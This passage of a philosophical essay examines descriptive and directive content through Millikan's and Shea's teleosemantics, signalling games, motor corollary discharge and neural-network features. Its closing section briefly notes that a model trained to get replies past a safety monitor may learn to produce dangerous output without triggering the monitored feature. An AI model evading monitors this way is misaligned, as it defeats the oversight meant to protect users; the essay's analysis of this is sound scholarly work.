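The most common way to resist Artiga's conclusion is to point to states that aren't tied to any one behaviour. He quotes the philosopher David Papineau, who thinks that an internal state loses its directive content when it stops being devoted to specific behavioural routines. Millikan makes a similar point about representations of properties that an animal can use for purposes not settled in advance. My belief that there is an umbrella in the closet might lead me to fetch it, lend it to a neighbour, or stop suspecting that Susan kept it. If the belief isn't supposed to make me do any particular thing, it seems to have nothing to direct.

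Artiga replies that the theory needs a definite set of effects even here. The state describes whatever condition made the reader's responses successful, and we can't identify this condition without knowing which responses count. He imagines that some beavers hide when they hear a slap, while others run away, attack, guard the burrow, or stop to think about what to do. The slap still describes a predator, because a predator's presence made each of these responses useful. But then the slap is also supposed to produce one of these responses. He adds that Millikan herself treats percepts as pushmi-pullyu, although what an animal perceives may lead it to do many different things.

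I think this reply proves less than Artiga needs. It shows that the set of responses must be definite, but a definite set can still be too broad to amount to an instruction. If direction of fit is defined in terms of fault, a directive must be something a reader can fail to carry out. A beaver that hears the slap complies with "hide, run, attack, guard the burrow or think" by doing almost anything except ignoring it. Shea's complaint that so broad an instruction explains too little also applies to the slap.

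Another reply limits pushmi-pullyu content to *basic* representations, such as the internal states of bacteria and frogs. Artiga answers that its supporters would have to find an objective property that separates basic representations from the rest and explains why the two groups should differ in content. That is difficult for Millikan, who sees a continuum between the two. She compares the simplest signals with zero, which is useful to count as a number because doing so shows how it relates to the numbers that follow. She also finds pushmi-pullyu representations in sophisticated human speech, so the property couldn't just be simplicity.

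Millikan has since replied that the argument rests on a misunderstanding of her position and omits features of it that are incompatible with the conclusion. Someone could also accept that her theory of content conflicts with pushmi-pullyu representations but reject the theory and keep the representations. The reason for believing in them is that simple organisms adjust their behaviour to their surroundings without inference, which doesn't depend on any particular theory of content. On this reply, though, the notion is less needed to explain adult human conversation, because speakers and hearers can make the inferences that chicks can't.

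Shea's definitions avoid Artiga's conclusion because a state can meet one without meeting the other. But in a simple system such as the robot, they could well give all four entries in the table. The match between the feature and the order helps explain the deliveries, and the feature's effect on the dock helps explain the successful reservations.

The two-reader argument gets more support from Shea's rule that a successful instruction doesn't automatically describe its own result. Under this rule, the feature describes the robot's arrival only once the scheduler uses it.

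### Can a state be both a belief and a desire?

An older objection, from moral philosophy, holds that nothing can have both directions of fit. Some philosophers have thought that judging an act right involves both believing something about it and being moved to do it, with the judgment itself being both states. Others call such a state a *besire*. Smith's dispositional account of direction of fit seems to rule besires out, because a state that was both a belief that *p* and a desire that *p* would have to both disappear and persist when the person perceived that not-*p*.

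This is a contradiction only if *p* is the same in both cases. The hen's call, for instance, has two contents. She should stop calling if the food has gone, and keep calling if the chicks haven't come yet. These tendencies conflict only when the food has gone and the chicks are still away, and then she should stop, because it's no use bringing chicks to a place without food. The moral besire also has two contents, since I can discover that I haven't yet kept my promise without discovering that it would be wrong to keep it.

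An opponent of besires can answer that two contents usually mean two states. A depressed person may still judge that she ought to keep her promise after losing all inclination to keep it, which suggests that her judgement and her motive were distinct from the start. We would need similar evidence about chicks to split the hen's call in two. For example, chicks might learn from the call where the food is, stay where they are, and use the information later.

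The objection is more serious when the contents coincide, as they do in the robot. Suppose a wheel jams near bay 5 and the robot clearly won't get to bay 7. For the steering circuit, the feature should keep marking bay 7 in case the wheel comes free, but for the scheduler it should change to bay 5. One feature can't do both, because whether it persists or changes, it does so for every circuit that reads it. On Smith's account, that would be enough to defeat the two-reader argument.

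On a functional account, the two demands conflict without contradicting each other. What the feature should do for each circuit follows from what that circuit's training rewarded, and one feature may not always meet both standards. The same conflict can arise with the catalogue notice. If a professor has stopped coming in, a dean who wants the professor back at work will leave the notice as it is, while a student would want it corrected. The notice could still have been an instruction to the professor and information for the student.

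The conflict also arises in only ten runs out of a hundred, those in which the robot doesn't arrive. In a normal run, the feature can serve both circuits throughout, because the robot's absence from bay 7 while it is on its way is no evidence that it won't be there when it needs the dock. If the robot failed much more often, a network would do better with a separate feature for the scheduler to read. Millikan thinks that the descriptive and directive contents of human intentions also coincide, since a person who intends to do something normally expects to do it.

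### Signalling games

Game theorists have tried to distinguish descriptions from instructions using models that specify what each player does. In a *signalling game*, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act.

The simplest version has two equally likely states, two signals (A and B) and two acts. Both players earn 1 if the receiver does act 1 in state 1 or act 2 in state 2, and both earn 0 otherwise. If the sender uses A for state 1 and B for state 2, and the receiver answers A with act 1 and B with act 2, they earn 1 every time. They do equally well if both swap the signals. If the sender ignores the state and always sends A, the receiver can only guess, and each player earns ½ on average.

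We can measure the information a signal gives about a condition as the base-2 logarithm of the condition's probability given the signal divided by its probability beforehand. When the players coordinate perfectly, signal A raises the probability of state 1 from ½ to 1, which is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. It also raises the probability of act 1 from ½ to 1, which is also 1 bit. Because the signal carries as much information about the act as about the state, we can't use this measure to choose between translating A as "it is state 1" and translating it as "do act 1".

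The two translations can be told apart when one of the players makes a mistake. If the sender mistakenly uses A in state 2 and the receiver does act 1, the description was false but the receiver followed the instruction. If the sender correctly uses A in state 1 and the receiver does act 2, the description was true but the receiver didn't follow the instruction. The signal therefore has both directions of fit for its one receiver, as the hen's call does.

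The two amounts of information can also differ when the players make mistakes, but this difference is weak evidence about direction of fit. Suppose that the sender chooses the right signal 90% of the time and the receiver gives the right response to it 80% of the time. If a player errs at rate *e*, the average information is 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). The signal therefore carries about 0.53 bits about the state and 0.28 bits about the act. If we called it descriptive because it carries more information about the state, we could make it directive just by training the receiver to make fewer mistakes than the sender.

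### Who has to deliberate

Lewis proposed a different test. A signal is imperative if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver only has to act, and indicative if the sender only reports and the receiver has to deliberate. If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral. Simon Huttegger develops this test in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007). He takes "deliberation" to cover any mechanism that processes information and eventually produces an output, so even a cell can deliberate.

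Huttegger suggests that the test makes sense of some animal calls. California ground squirrels seem to have one alarm call for hawks and another for ground predators, but they sometimes use the hawk call for a ground predator that is already close and the ground call for a hawk that is still far away. He suggests that the hawk call may be an imperative for urgent cases, when stopping to think may be fatal, and the ground call an indicative for when there is time to decide. He similarly suggests that the vervet monkeys' leopard call is an imperative and their snake call an indicative, since monkeys that hear the snake call still have to decide what to do.

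In Huttegger's first model, the sender must deliberate in state 1 and the receiver must deliberate in state 2. Both earn 1 if the receiver chooses the right act and only the right player deliberates, and 0 otherwise. Each player has sixteen strategies, since there are four ways to assign signals (or acts) and four ways to decide when to deliberate. He simulated a population of senders and a population of receivers in which strategies with above-average payoffs became more common. In every simulation, both populations ended in one of the two arrangements that always earn 1, where one signal was imperative and the other indicative.

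He then raised the payoff to ½ for cases where the act was right but the wrong player had deliberated. The populations reached each of the two perfect arrangements about 40% of the time. In the remaining cases, one population always deliberated and the other never did, which gives an average payoff of ¾. By Lewis's test, both signals would then be of the same kind.

The test doesn't fit the robot well. The scheduler can reserve a dock as soon as it reads the feature, without deliberating, but it still relies on the robot's arrival. The test also depends partly on the sender, and two readers of one signal share a sender. If the sender has to deliberate, the signal can be imperative for a reader that reacts at once, but it can't be indicative for another reader, because an indicative signal requires a sender that doesn't deliberate.

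### Zollman's two receivers and later proposals

Zollman objected that Huttegger's signals still carry perfect information about both states and acts. Chen (2025) explains in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* that Zollman wanted an indicative to carry perfect information about the state but not about the act, and an imperative to do the reverse. He obtained this result with one sender and two receivers. In state 1, the first receiver should do act 1 and the second should do act 2, and in state 2 they should swap.

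The sender can solve the problem by sending both receivers the same signal, say A in state 1 and B in state 2, and letting each respond in its own way. A then always means state 1, but averaged over the receivers it leads to each act half the time, so it carries no information about the act. Zollman counts it as indicative. The sender can instead send A to whichever receiver should do act 1 and B to the other. A then always leads to act 1, but the sender uses it in both states, so Zollman counts it as imperative.

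The indicative solution resembles the robot in having one signal and two readers with different jobs, but Zollman's label depends on averaging over the readers. For the first reader alone, signal A carries a full bit about the state and a full bit about the act, as in the simplest game. The same is true for the second reader, although its act is different. So for each reader separately, the signal both describes and directs, like the hen's call.

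Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, doubts that deliberation is the right criterion, because linguists don't decide whether a sentence is an imperative by asking who deliberated. He proposes using the criteria they use to distinguish clause types across languages, and gives one model based on what signals denote and another based on their effect in conversation. He thinks the effect of giving a directive requires meanings and social norms to evolve together. Chen notes that Franke's objection about how linguists identify imperatives has less force against Huttegger's animal examples.

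Chen's own model is about how language marks the difference between a statement and a command. "The door is closed" and "Close the door" are about the same condition, but their grammar shows which is the command. In his game, a state has three parts, *a*, *b* and *c*, each with two possible values. The sender sees *a* and *b*, while the receiver sees *c* and a two-part message. The right act depends only on *b* when *a* has its first value, and on both *b* and *c* when *a* has its second.

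There are 24 ways to pair the four possible messages with the four combinations of *a* and *b*. In eight of them, one part of the message gives the value of *b*, and the other tracks *a* and so shows whether knowing *b* is enough to act on. In simulations, players who found a perfect solution arrived at one of these eight about a third of the time. Chen reads the part that tracks *a* as a marker that distinguishes imperatives from indicatives, but he concedes that someone could read the whole message as descriptive, with that part only reporting *a*.

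Chen's marker is part of the message, so every receiver would get the same one. The robot's feature needn't contain a marker, because the difference lies in what the circuits reading it do. Asking whether a signal alone can determine the act doesn't help either, since both the steering circuit and the scheduler can act on the feature alone.

None of these games includes the relation that matters for the robot, in which one receiver's act creates the condition another receiver relies on. We can add it to a small game. The sender sees whether the order is for bay 7 or bay 8, with equal probability, and always signals the correct bay. A driver earns 1 for taking the robot to the bay on the order. A scheduler earns 1 for reserving the dock at whichever bay the robot reaches. The driver takes the robot to the signalled bay 90% of the time and to the other bay the rest of the time.

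The signal carries about 0.53 bits of information about where the robot will end up. The driver and the scheduler get the same information about the same event, although for the driver it concerns its own act and for the scheduler it concerns the state of the world. So no measure of this information can show that the signal has different directions of fit for the two receivers.

The payoffs do show the difference. Both receivers earn 0.9 on average. If we could change the scheduler's copy of the signal in the bad runs to match the bay where the robot would end up, the scheduler's average would rise to 1, but the same change to the driver's copy would not raise the driver's average.

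## Motor commands and intentions that are read twice

Animals face much the same problem as the hypothetical warehouse robot's scheduler. When an animal moves, parts of its nervous system that don't control the movement often have to adjust to it before the senses can register it. They can do this because corollary discharge (also called *efference copy*) brings them the motor command or a copy of it. Shea remarks that a single organism seldom sends one representation to two entirely separate systems, but that corollary discharge may be a relatively clear case of this.

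His simplest example is *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. When the worm senses pressure at its front end, a reflex steadies its position. But the worm also senses pressure there when it pushes itself forward, and then the reflex would hold it back. The signal that drives the worm forward therefore also cancels the reflex. On Shea's reading, the signal instructs the worm to move forward and informs the stabilising mechanism that it is about to do so. He also mentions a reading on which the signal gives two instructions, one to move and one to switch the reflex off. As with the robot's scheduler, both readings can be true, because they concern different conditions. The signal has to switch the reflex off, but doing so is useful only if the worm is about to push forward.

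### Flies and fish with inverted vision

In the first experimental demonstrations, in 1950, the German physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt put a hoverfly inside a cylinder with vertical stripes. When they turned the cylinder to the right, the fly turned right too. When the fly turned of its own accord, the stripes also swept across its eyes, but the reflex didn't turn it back. To test whether the reflex is off during voluntary movement, they twisted the fly's head through 180 degrees and fixed it there, which reversed the direction in which the stripes seemed to move. The fly then circled, whereas it would have moved about normally if the reflex had been off.

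Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the command to turn produces an expectation of how the image will move, which the visual system subtracts from what the eyes register. Suppose a normal fly turns right at 10 degrees a second, so the stripes move left across its eyes at the same speed. If we count motion to the right as positive, the eyes register −10, the expectation is −10, and the difference is zero, so the reflex does nothing. After the operation, the eyes register +10 but the expectation is still −10, which leaves +20. The reflex then turns the fly further to the right, so the difference grows and the fly keeps circling.

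In the same year, the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry reported that fish swam in circles after he rotated an eye by 180 degrees. He explained the circling in a similar way and introduced the term "corollary discharge".

These experiments are good evidence that the visual system receives something that varies with the command, but they don't show that it reads the same state as the muscles. Shea adds in a note that an efference "copy" may involve two vehicles, one that instructs the animal to move and another that describes the coming movement. If so, premise 4 of the five-step argument would be false.

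### Bracing before the arm goes up

Shea's main example is a person raising an arm while standing. A quick lift at first pushes the rest of the body backwards and downwards, and it shifts the centre of gravity. According to Yiou, Caderby and Hussein's *Adaptability of anticipatory postural adjustments associated with voluntary movement* (2012), Leonardo da Vinci wrote in about 1500 that a man who extends his arm in front of him must move an equal weight backwards. In 1967, Russian researchers reported that a muscle at the back of the thigh becomes active before the shoulder muscle that lifts the arm.

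Shea cites a 1981 paper on the subject by Simon Bouisset and Maurice Zattara, who later measured the sequence in more detail. In *Posturo-kinetic organisation during the early phase of voluntary upper limb movement*, Zattara and Bouisset (1988) asked people to raise both arms, one arm, or one arm with added weight, always as fast as they could. Electrodes on the skin recorded activity in the shoulder muscle and the main muscles of the legs, pelvis and trunk, while small accelerometers measured how the wrist and other parts of the body moved. Activity in the legs, pelvis and trunk changed before the shoulder muscle became active, and the rest of the body began to accelerate before the wrist did. The pattern depended on which movement was about to follow.

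Brown and Frank (1987), in *Influence of event anticipation on postural actions accompanying voluntary movement*, report a lead of up to 90 milliseconds across several earlier experiments, including the 1981 one. Yiou and colleagues report that a postural muscle, once active, takes 80 to 100 milliseconds to produce an effective force. A leg muscle that starts 90 milliseconds early is therefore ready about when it is needed. Feedback from the moving arm can't have triggered the leg muscle, because the arm hadn't moved yet.

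On Shea's analysis, the command has the directive content *raise the arm* because it correlates with the arm's going up and its function is to produce this movement. Bracing the legs and trunk helps the person stay upright only if the arm does go up. Otherwise it wastes effort and tips the body the other way. People keep bracing in response to the command because the arm is usually up shortly afterwards. This correlation helps to explain how they stay upright, so the command also has the descriptive content *the arm will shortly be up*.

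The command also passes Shea's test for describing something that it causes. The bracing would work just as well if the signal had no effect on the arm and only detected some other sign that the arm was about to go up.

Suppose somebody grabs my wrist just as I start to raise my arm. My legs brace, my arm stays down, and I sway forwards. The command was fine as an instruction to the arm, and it was the movement that failed. But the command upset my balance because it didn't match what the arm did.

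### Is there one command, and what is the bracing for?

This is a two-reader case only if one state controls both the arm and the bracing. Zattara and Bouisset think that the two "appear to be parts of the same motor program". Brown and Frank disagree. In their experiment, six women stood holding a stiff handle and had to push or pull it as soon as a signal appeared. A light beforehand showed either that one direction was 80% likely or that both were equally likely.

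Three of the women reacted more slowly when the less likely direction came up. In these trials, their shoulder muscles started later than when the two directions were equally likely, but their leg muscles didn't. The average gap between leg and shoulder grew from 98 to 188 milliseconds. Brown and Frank conclude that separate commands can control the legs and the arms. However, they recorded only four of these trials for each woman, and the other three women didn't show the effect.

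Other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the legs simply respond to the shoulder's command. *Modulation of anticipatory postural adjustments in a reactive and a self-triggered mode* describes five people who made nearly the same arm movement either in response to a signal or when they chose to. They braced more when they chose the moment. On the other hand, *Arm raising in humans under loaded vs. unloaded and bipedal vs. unipedal* reports that the timing of a trunk muscle on the opposite side of the body stays tied to that of the shoulder muscle in both fast and slow movements. But as Brown and Frank point out, stability may require a particular interval, and two commands could produce that interval as easily as one.

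Even two commands could have a common source. Brown and Frank suggest that a higher level of control determines the timing of both. If that level contains a state that specifies the movement, Shea's analysis could apply to that state rather than the command that reaches the shoulder. The example would still have one vehicle and two readers, but the vehicle would be more like a plan than a muscle command.

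Researchers also disagree about what the leg contractions do. *Poised for movement* argues that they provide the impetus for the movement instead of keeping the centre of mass still. If so, the legs help carry out the command, and the command would be directive for them too.

In walking, early muscle activity can help produce the first step or prepare for it. Activity around the ankles before the step helps propel the body forwards, and its size predicts how fast the person sets off. Other early adjustments prepare for the step by shifting the body's weight sideways, so that it doesn't topple towards the leg about to leave the ground.

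The evidence that Yiou and colleagues review favours the view that the body's preparation for raising an arm serves balance. Before the arm moves, the centre of gravity accelerates forwards and upwards, opposite to the direction in which the arm will push it. This preparation is greater when the arm moves faster or carries a weight, and smaller when the person leans against a wall or sits.

The effect of the wall also suggests that the postural system combines the coming arm movement with the person's present posture. The command therefore seems more like information than a simple instruction for how hard to tense the legs. This evidence is only suggestive, because a common planner could have worked out both the arm movement and the bracing.

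### When a prediction comes between command and reader

Shea reaches a different verdict on the *predictive comparator*, a mechanism in some models of motor control. A controller sends a command to the muscles and a copy to a *forward model*, which predicts the resulting state. The comparator compares this prediction with the desired state. If the hand should move 30 centimetres and the forward model predicts 27, the system can adjust the command for the missing 3 centimetres before feedback arrives. When feedback arrives, the system compares it with a delayed version of the prediction and corrects its estimate.

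Shea says that in this mechanism the prediction is descriptive but the command is purely directive. Because the command correlates with the movement, the system can generate a prediction from it, but that prediction is a separate state produced by a further processing step.

One could object that the verdict depends on how finely we divide the processing. Both the bracing and the comparator rely on the correlation between command and movement, and almost any reader does some processing before it produces an output. If a single extra step can remove the command's descriptive content, then describing the postural system in more detail could remove it from the arm-raising example too.

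Shea's requirement that an explanation be unmediated gives him a better answer than counting steps. Suppose the command alone correctly indicates the movement 90% of the time, but a forward model that also allows for the weight of the held object is correct 97% of the time. The accuracy of the prediction then explains the comparator's success, and the command contributes only by helping to produce the prediction. If a neuron passed the command on unchanged, it would also be correct 90% of the time and would add nothing to the explanation. So an extra step matters if it produces a state that tracks the relevant condition better.

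Shea reasons similarly about a network in monkey prefrontal cortex that selects the direction of eye movements. The network's output correlates with facts about the stimulus, but other states in the network correlate with those facts more closely, so he counts the output as purely directive.

This makes the distinction principled, but it may undermine Shea's main example. Yiou and colleagues report that researchers have taken anticipatory bracing to reflect a forward model that allows for the effects of the coming disturbance. If the nervous system first predicts how the arm will disturb the body and then braces accordingly, Shea should probably say that the arm command is purely directive there too. His classification of the command would then depend on whether the nervous system forms a separate prediction, which we can't determine from muscle timing.

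Millikan's definition gives a different result for the comparator, because the forward model is itself a reader. Its function is to predict where the hand will go, and it can do this as designed only if the muscles are about to contract as the command specifies. If an anaesthetic has blocked the nerves to the arm, the prediction will be wrong even though the forward model calculated it correctly.

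For the forward model, then, the command describes the upcoming muscle contractions, which the command is also supposed to cause. It doesn't need to describe where the hand will end up, because the forward model computes that. The comparator is therefore still a two-reader case on Millikan's account, but the condition the readers share is the muscle contractions, which are causally closer to the command than the hand's final position is.

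The same choice arises in a neural network with several layers between a feature and the output. On Shea's account, we would have to check whether some later state tracks the relevant condition better than the feature does. On Millikan's, we would start with the circuit that reads the feature and ask what must be true for that circuit to do its job.

### Intentions as facts about the future

Millikan suggests that human intentions have two uses. Suppose a woman intends to take an early train to Leeds on Friday. The intention gets her to the station, and it also leads her to turn down lunch at home and book a table in Leeds. If she oversleeps, she fails to carry out her intention, and the booking also turns out to be a mistake because it relied on her being in Leeds.

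Philosophers have often thought that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that they will do it. They usually treat this as a question about the concept of intention, but Millikan thinks it could be a fact about biology. She argues that if the brain already has a representation of what a person is going to do, making another one for planning would waste space. It would be simpler to reuse the first one as a description of the future.

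This is an argument from economy, and she doesn't cite an experiment showing that one state does both jobs. The predictive comparator weakens the argument, since it would use a second state even though the command already correlates with the movement. A second state can be useful if it includes information that the first leaves out. Planning may similarly require an estimate of how likely a person is to carry out an intention, which the intention itself may not specify.

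The philosopher Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies, but who doubts that he is succeeding. If an intention always described its own fulfilment, the man would apparently have to believe what he doubts. Millikan could reply that the planning system gives some intentions less weight than others. The man's intention could still guide his hand at full strength while he plans for the possibility that only six copies come out. But the planning system would then need information about the intention's reliability from a source other than the intention itself.

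Millikan also cites evidence from the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod that imagining a movement and performing it partly involve the same brain area. Jeannerod suggests that people can imagine a movement without making it because the brain inhibits the usual connections to the motor pathways. If so, one reader of the state would be temporarily disconnected while others continued to use it. This wouldn't make the state a description of the future, because people can usefully imagine movements they will never make.

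### Cells that respond to acting and watching

Millikan's other neural example is a group of cells in the premotor cortex of monkeys, now known as *mirror neurons*. She cites a 1988 report that they fire both when a monkey is about to pick up a small piece of food with its fingers and when it watches another monkey do so. She speculates that children imitate others using similar states, which describe what another person is doing and direct the child to do the same. In support, she mentions an infant who appeared to imitate facial expressions 40 minutes after birth.

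The evidence that newborns imitate has since weakened considerably. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 infants repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no evidence of imitation.

There is better evidence for the double response in monkeys, but a cell that fires in two situations doesn't necessarily have two readers. To show that it does, we would need to know where its signals go and what the receiving circuits do with them. Alexander Kraskov and colleagues (2009) identified one destination by recording premotor neurons whose fibres reach the spinal cord. About half changed their firing when the monkey watched somebody grasp an object. Some that fired strongly during the monkey's own grasp fired less while it watched, which may help keep it still. The spinal cord can therefore receive different signals from these cells when the monkey acts and when it watches.

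Researchers disagree more about whether any other circuit uses the firing as information about the animal being watched. Shea mentions a dispute about whether mirror neurons represent another agent's goals or only patterns of action. Gregory Hickok (2009) argued that no direct evidence showed that mirror neurons enable monkeys to understand actions. Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur (2022) reviewed later work, mainly on humans, and concluded that brain areas associated with mirror neurons help people to distinguish movements, such as types of grip, but not to infer intentions. They also found strong evidence that these areas help people to copy body movements.

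That conclusion fits Millikan's suggestion about imitation better than it fits the more ambitious claims about understanding. But brain imaging and stimulation measure or affect whole areas containing many neurons, so they can't show that the state that describes another person's movement is the same one that directs the imitator's.

### Where the conditions coincide

Shea agrees with Millikan that the bee's dance has different descriptive and directive conditions. He finds the same difference in ALCOVE, a model of how people learn to sort objects into categories. Its output describes an object as belonging to category A and directs the system to put it in box A. In his account of corollary discharge, by contrast, the descriptive and directive contents often concern the same condition. The cases divide as follows, assuming that a single state really has both roles in each.

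| Case | Condition to bring about | Condition to rely on | Same condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm-raising | The arm goes up | The arm will be up | Yes |
| Predictive comparator, on Millikan's definition | The muscles contract as commanded | The muscles will contract as commanded | Yes |
| Intention used in planning | The person does the intended act | The person will do the intended act | Yes |
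| ALCOVE's output | The object goes into box A | The object belongs to category A | No |
| Mirror neurons, on Millikan's suggestion about imitation | The imitator makes the movement | Another individual is making the movement | No |

The hoverfly is harder to classify. When a gust of wind turns the fly, its visual system shouldn't cancel the resulting image motion, because the reflex needs to correct the fly's course. The visual system therefore relies on the fly turning under its own power, not just on it turning, so Shea gives the descriptive content of a corollary discharge as *I am actively moving thus and so*.

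Shea's definition concerns *producing* a condition, so, as in Searle's rope-and-pulley example, it isn't enough for the result to come about in some other way. On that understanding, the command's directive and descriptive conditions both require the fly to turn itself right. If the command fails to reach the muscles and a gust turns the fly right, the fly hasn't carried out the instruction, and the description is false too. The two conditions would differ if the directive one required only that the fly turn right, whatever the cause.

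## Which readers count

In corollary discharge, every reader of the motor command is part of the animal that issued it, and evolution shaped the readers along with the mechanism that produces the command. Other users of a state have no such history. Some bats find frogs by flying towards their mating calls. A bat takes the call as input and uses it to do its own job, so it is a reader in the loose sense used so far. But if any user could give a state a direction of fit, the five-step argument would also hold for footprints and smoke, because some animal or person can always use them as evidence. The argument therefore has to restrict which users count as readers, and this restriction will also determine what we should say about the circuits, probes and monitors that read a network's features.

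### The bat and the frog

The call is clearly a signal for a female frog. Stegmann (2005), in *John Maynard Smith's notion of animal signals*, explains that the biologist John Maynard Smith counted a trait as a signal if it changes another organism's behaviour to the sender's benefit, evolved to do so, and works through an evolved response in the receiver. The bat may well have an evolved response to the call. But attracting bats doesn't benefit the frog, and the call didn't evolve to attract them.

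Millikan's theory imposes a similar requirement. As Artiga formulates it, producer and reader must have evolved together, so that the producer can do its job in the normal way only if the reader is present and doing its own. Frogs' calls helped frogs reproduce because females heard them and came, and the calls would have helped at least as much without bats.

The requirement makes sense if direction of fit is a matter of fault. If an echo from the bank sends a bat to the wrong side of the pond, the bat goes hungry, but nothing in the frog has failed. A call that regularly misled bats would be an improvement for the frog. If the same echo misleads a female, the call has failed to do what calls are for. So the call is supposed to match the frog's location for the female but not for the bat. The bat's brain may contain a state that is supposed to match the frog's location, and the call is evidence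 that helps produce it. Shea's theory has much the same result, because his definitions apply to a system's internal states and the call is outside the bat.

In a later paper, *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* (2009), Stegmann rejects the requirement. He argues that many animal signals lack the cooperation between producer and reader that Millikan's theory requires, and that readers alone make something a representation and determine its content. This view, he says, has the advantage, among others, of explaining how the same trait can mean different things to different readers.

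That would make the two-reader case easy to find. The call could describe a mate's location to the female and prey's location to the bat. But the view also seems to imply that when a mouse rustles dry leaves, the rustle describes the mouse's location to an owl that has evolved to hunt by sound. We could accept this, but then "the rustle is supposed to match the mouse's location" would mean only that the owl does better when it matches. Under Millikan's requirement, "supposed to" means more than this, because something can also go wrong on the producer's side.

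### Passive readers

Some philosophers think that mutual adaptation is still too weak. In a flintlock pistol, the maker designed the flint to produce a spark and the powder to explode when the spark touches it, but it would be odd to say that the spark tells the powder anything. The hormone vasopressin raises a similar doubt. The brain releases it when the blood is too concentrated, and it makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. We can explain this causally, and calling the hormone a message adds little.

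One response is to require an active reader, in which the mechanism that registers the state is separate from the mechanism that produces the behaviour. For example, smelling an alarm chemical triggers ants to rush towards its source, but they can use the same legs and motor system when they smell nothing. Similarly, a circuit in a neural network that declines requests might respond to features for violence, medical advice or missing information. Each feature would then select an output that the network can also produce without it.

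The philosopher Rosa Cao is more demanding. According to *Evolving Enactivism*, she holds that neurons could receive only "vanishingly little" content, and that the best example of a user of semantic information is a whole organism, which is flexible and competent to act. Her view makes the two-reader case harder to defend, because a circuit is much more like a group of neurons than an organism. A layer has no successes of its own and only contributes to the network's. But vanishingly little content may be enough to have a direction of fit. The argument requires only that one circuit's job is to bring about a condition that another circuit's job depends on.

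### Does training give a layer a job?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theorists usually take an item's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Engineers do not breed a network's layers but train them, usually by *gradient descent*, which computes how a small change to each weight would affect the *loss*, a measure of the network's error, and then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss.

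Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training is enough like natural selection to confer functions. Natural selection preserves traits because of the effects of their earlier instances, and training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others. In both cases, we can explain why something exists by what it does. Butlin concedes that persisting because of one's effects isn't always enough for a function. In an example he cites, a leak in a gas hose lasts because the gas overcomes whoever comes to mend it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Shea deals with such cases by listing the processes that confer functions, which include learning from feedback.

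We can check whether gradient descent also adapts producer and reader to each other. Recall that a feature of strength *a* and direction *v* adds *a*(*w*·*v*) to the weighted sum computed by a reader with weights *w*. Let *g* be the amount by which the loss would change for each unit added to that sum. If two readers use the feature, the effect of its strength on the loss is

d*L*/d*a* = *g*₁(*w*₁·*v*) + *g*₂(*w*₂·*v*).

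Take the earlier overlaps of 0.8 and −0.5. If *g*₁ is −0.3 and *g*₂ is 0.2, the result is −0.24 − 0.10 = −0.34. A stronger feature would help both readers, so training adjusts the producer to strengthen it. If *g*₂ is −0.6 instead, the result is −0.24 + 0.30 = 0.06. A stronger feature would now help the first reader but hurt the second, and training weakens it slightly because the effect on the second is larger. Training also changes each reader's overlap with the feature in proportion to −*ga*, so a reader adapts to the feature on inputs where the feature is active.

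The producer therefore adapts to every reader that affects the loss, and each reader adapts to the producer. Influence alone wouldn't be enough, since bats also influence frog evolution by eating the frogs they find. But frogs gain when bats fail, whereas a mistake by either reader in the network raises the same loss that training adjusts the producer to lower. So two circuits in one network are more like the legs and shoulder of one person than like a bat and a female frog. An exception would be a network trained against an opponent, where each side gains when the other fails.

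Circuits trained on a single loss can still have different jobs, just as the heart and the kidneys do, though both contribute to the same reproductive success. An overlap between a reader's weights and a feature doesn't prove that the reader has the job of using that feature, because some overlaps are left over from the random values with which training began and make no difference to the loss. One test would be to change the overlap slightly and continue training on the original data. If training restores the old value because the change raised the loss, then training was maintaining the overlap for its effect. This test could miss readers with backups, since another circuit might take over the work before the overlap recovers.

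Engineers usually stop updating a model's weights before they release it. On a historical account of function, the model's circuits keep the functions that training gave them. Butlin likewise holds that a system that can no longer learn is still an agent if the right kind of learning produced its behaviour.

### Probes, monitors and late arrivals

A researcher's probe is much like the bat. Training the probe on labelled examples adapts it to the feature but leaves the network's weights, and so the feature itself, unchanged. If the probe gives a wrong answer, the network may still be doing everything it was trained to do. On Millikan's theory, the probe is an eavesdropper. Even if it finds a direction that tracks true statements perfectly, this doesn't give the direction the function of matching the truth.

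Shea's theory doesn't require a cooperative producer, but we do have to say which system's success we are explaining. The probe plays no part in the network's success. We could treat the network and the probe as one larger system that learned to label texts, and the feature's correlation with the truth would then help explain that system's success. But the feature would have that content only in the larger system.

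Suppose that engineers add a monitor to a finished model, and the monitor blocks the reply whenever a feature for dangerous chemistry is active. Unlike a probe, the monitor changes what users see. On Millikan's theory it is still an eavesdropper, though a benign one, because the feature's producer never adapted to it. On Shea's theory, the model and monitor together can have the task function of withholding dangerous replies. Feedback stabilised this function when the engineers trained the monitor. The feature's correlation with danger explains how the combined system performs the function, so the feature is descriptive in that system.

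Millikan's verdict can change if engineers later train the model with the monitor running. If training rewards the model when the monitor is correct, the producer starts to adapt to the monitor, and the monitor becomes a proper reader. If training rewards only replies that get past the monitor, the model may learn to produce dangerous replies without activating the feature. The monitor would then be like the bat, because the producer does better when the monitor fails.

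The last case is a layer that engineers fine-tune (train further on a new task) while keeping the feature and everything before it frozen. The robot's scheduler would be such a reader if engineers added it later. Millikan's definition of a descriptive representation seemed to count that scheduler, because training made it depend on a match between the feature and the robot's location. But the scheduler doesn't meet her stricter requirement of mutual adaptation, because the frozen feature couldn't adapt to it.

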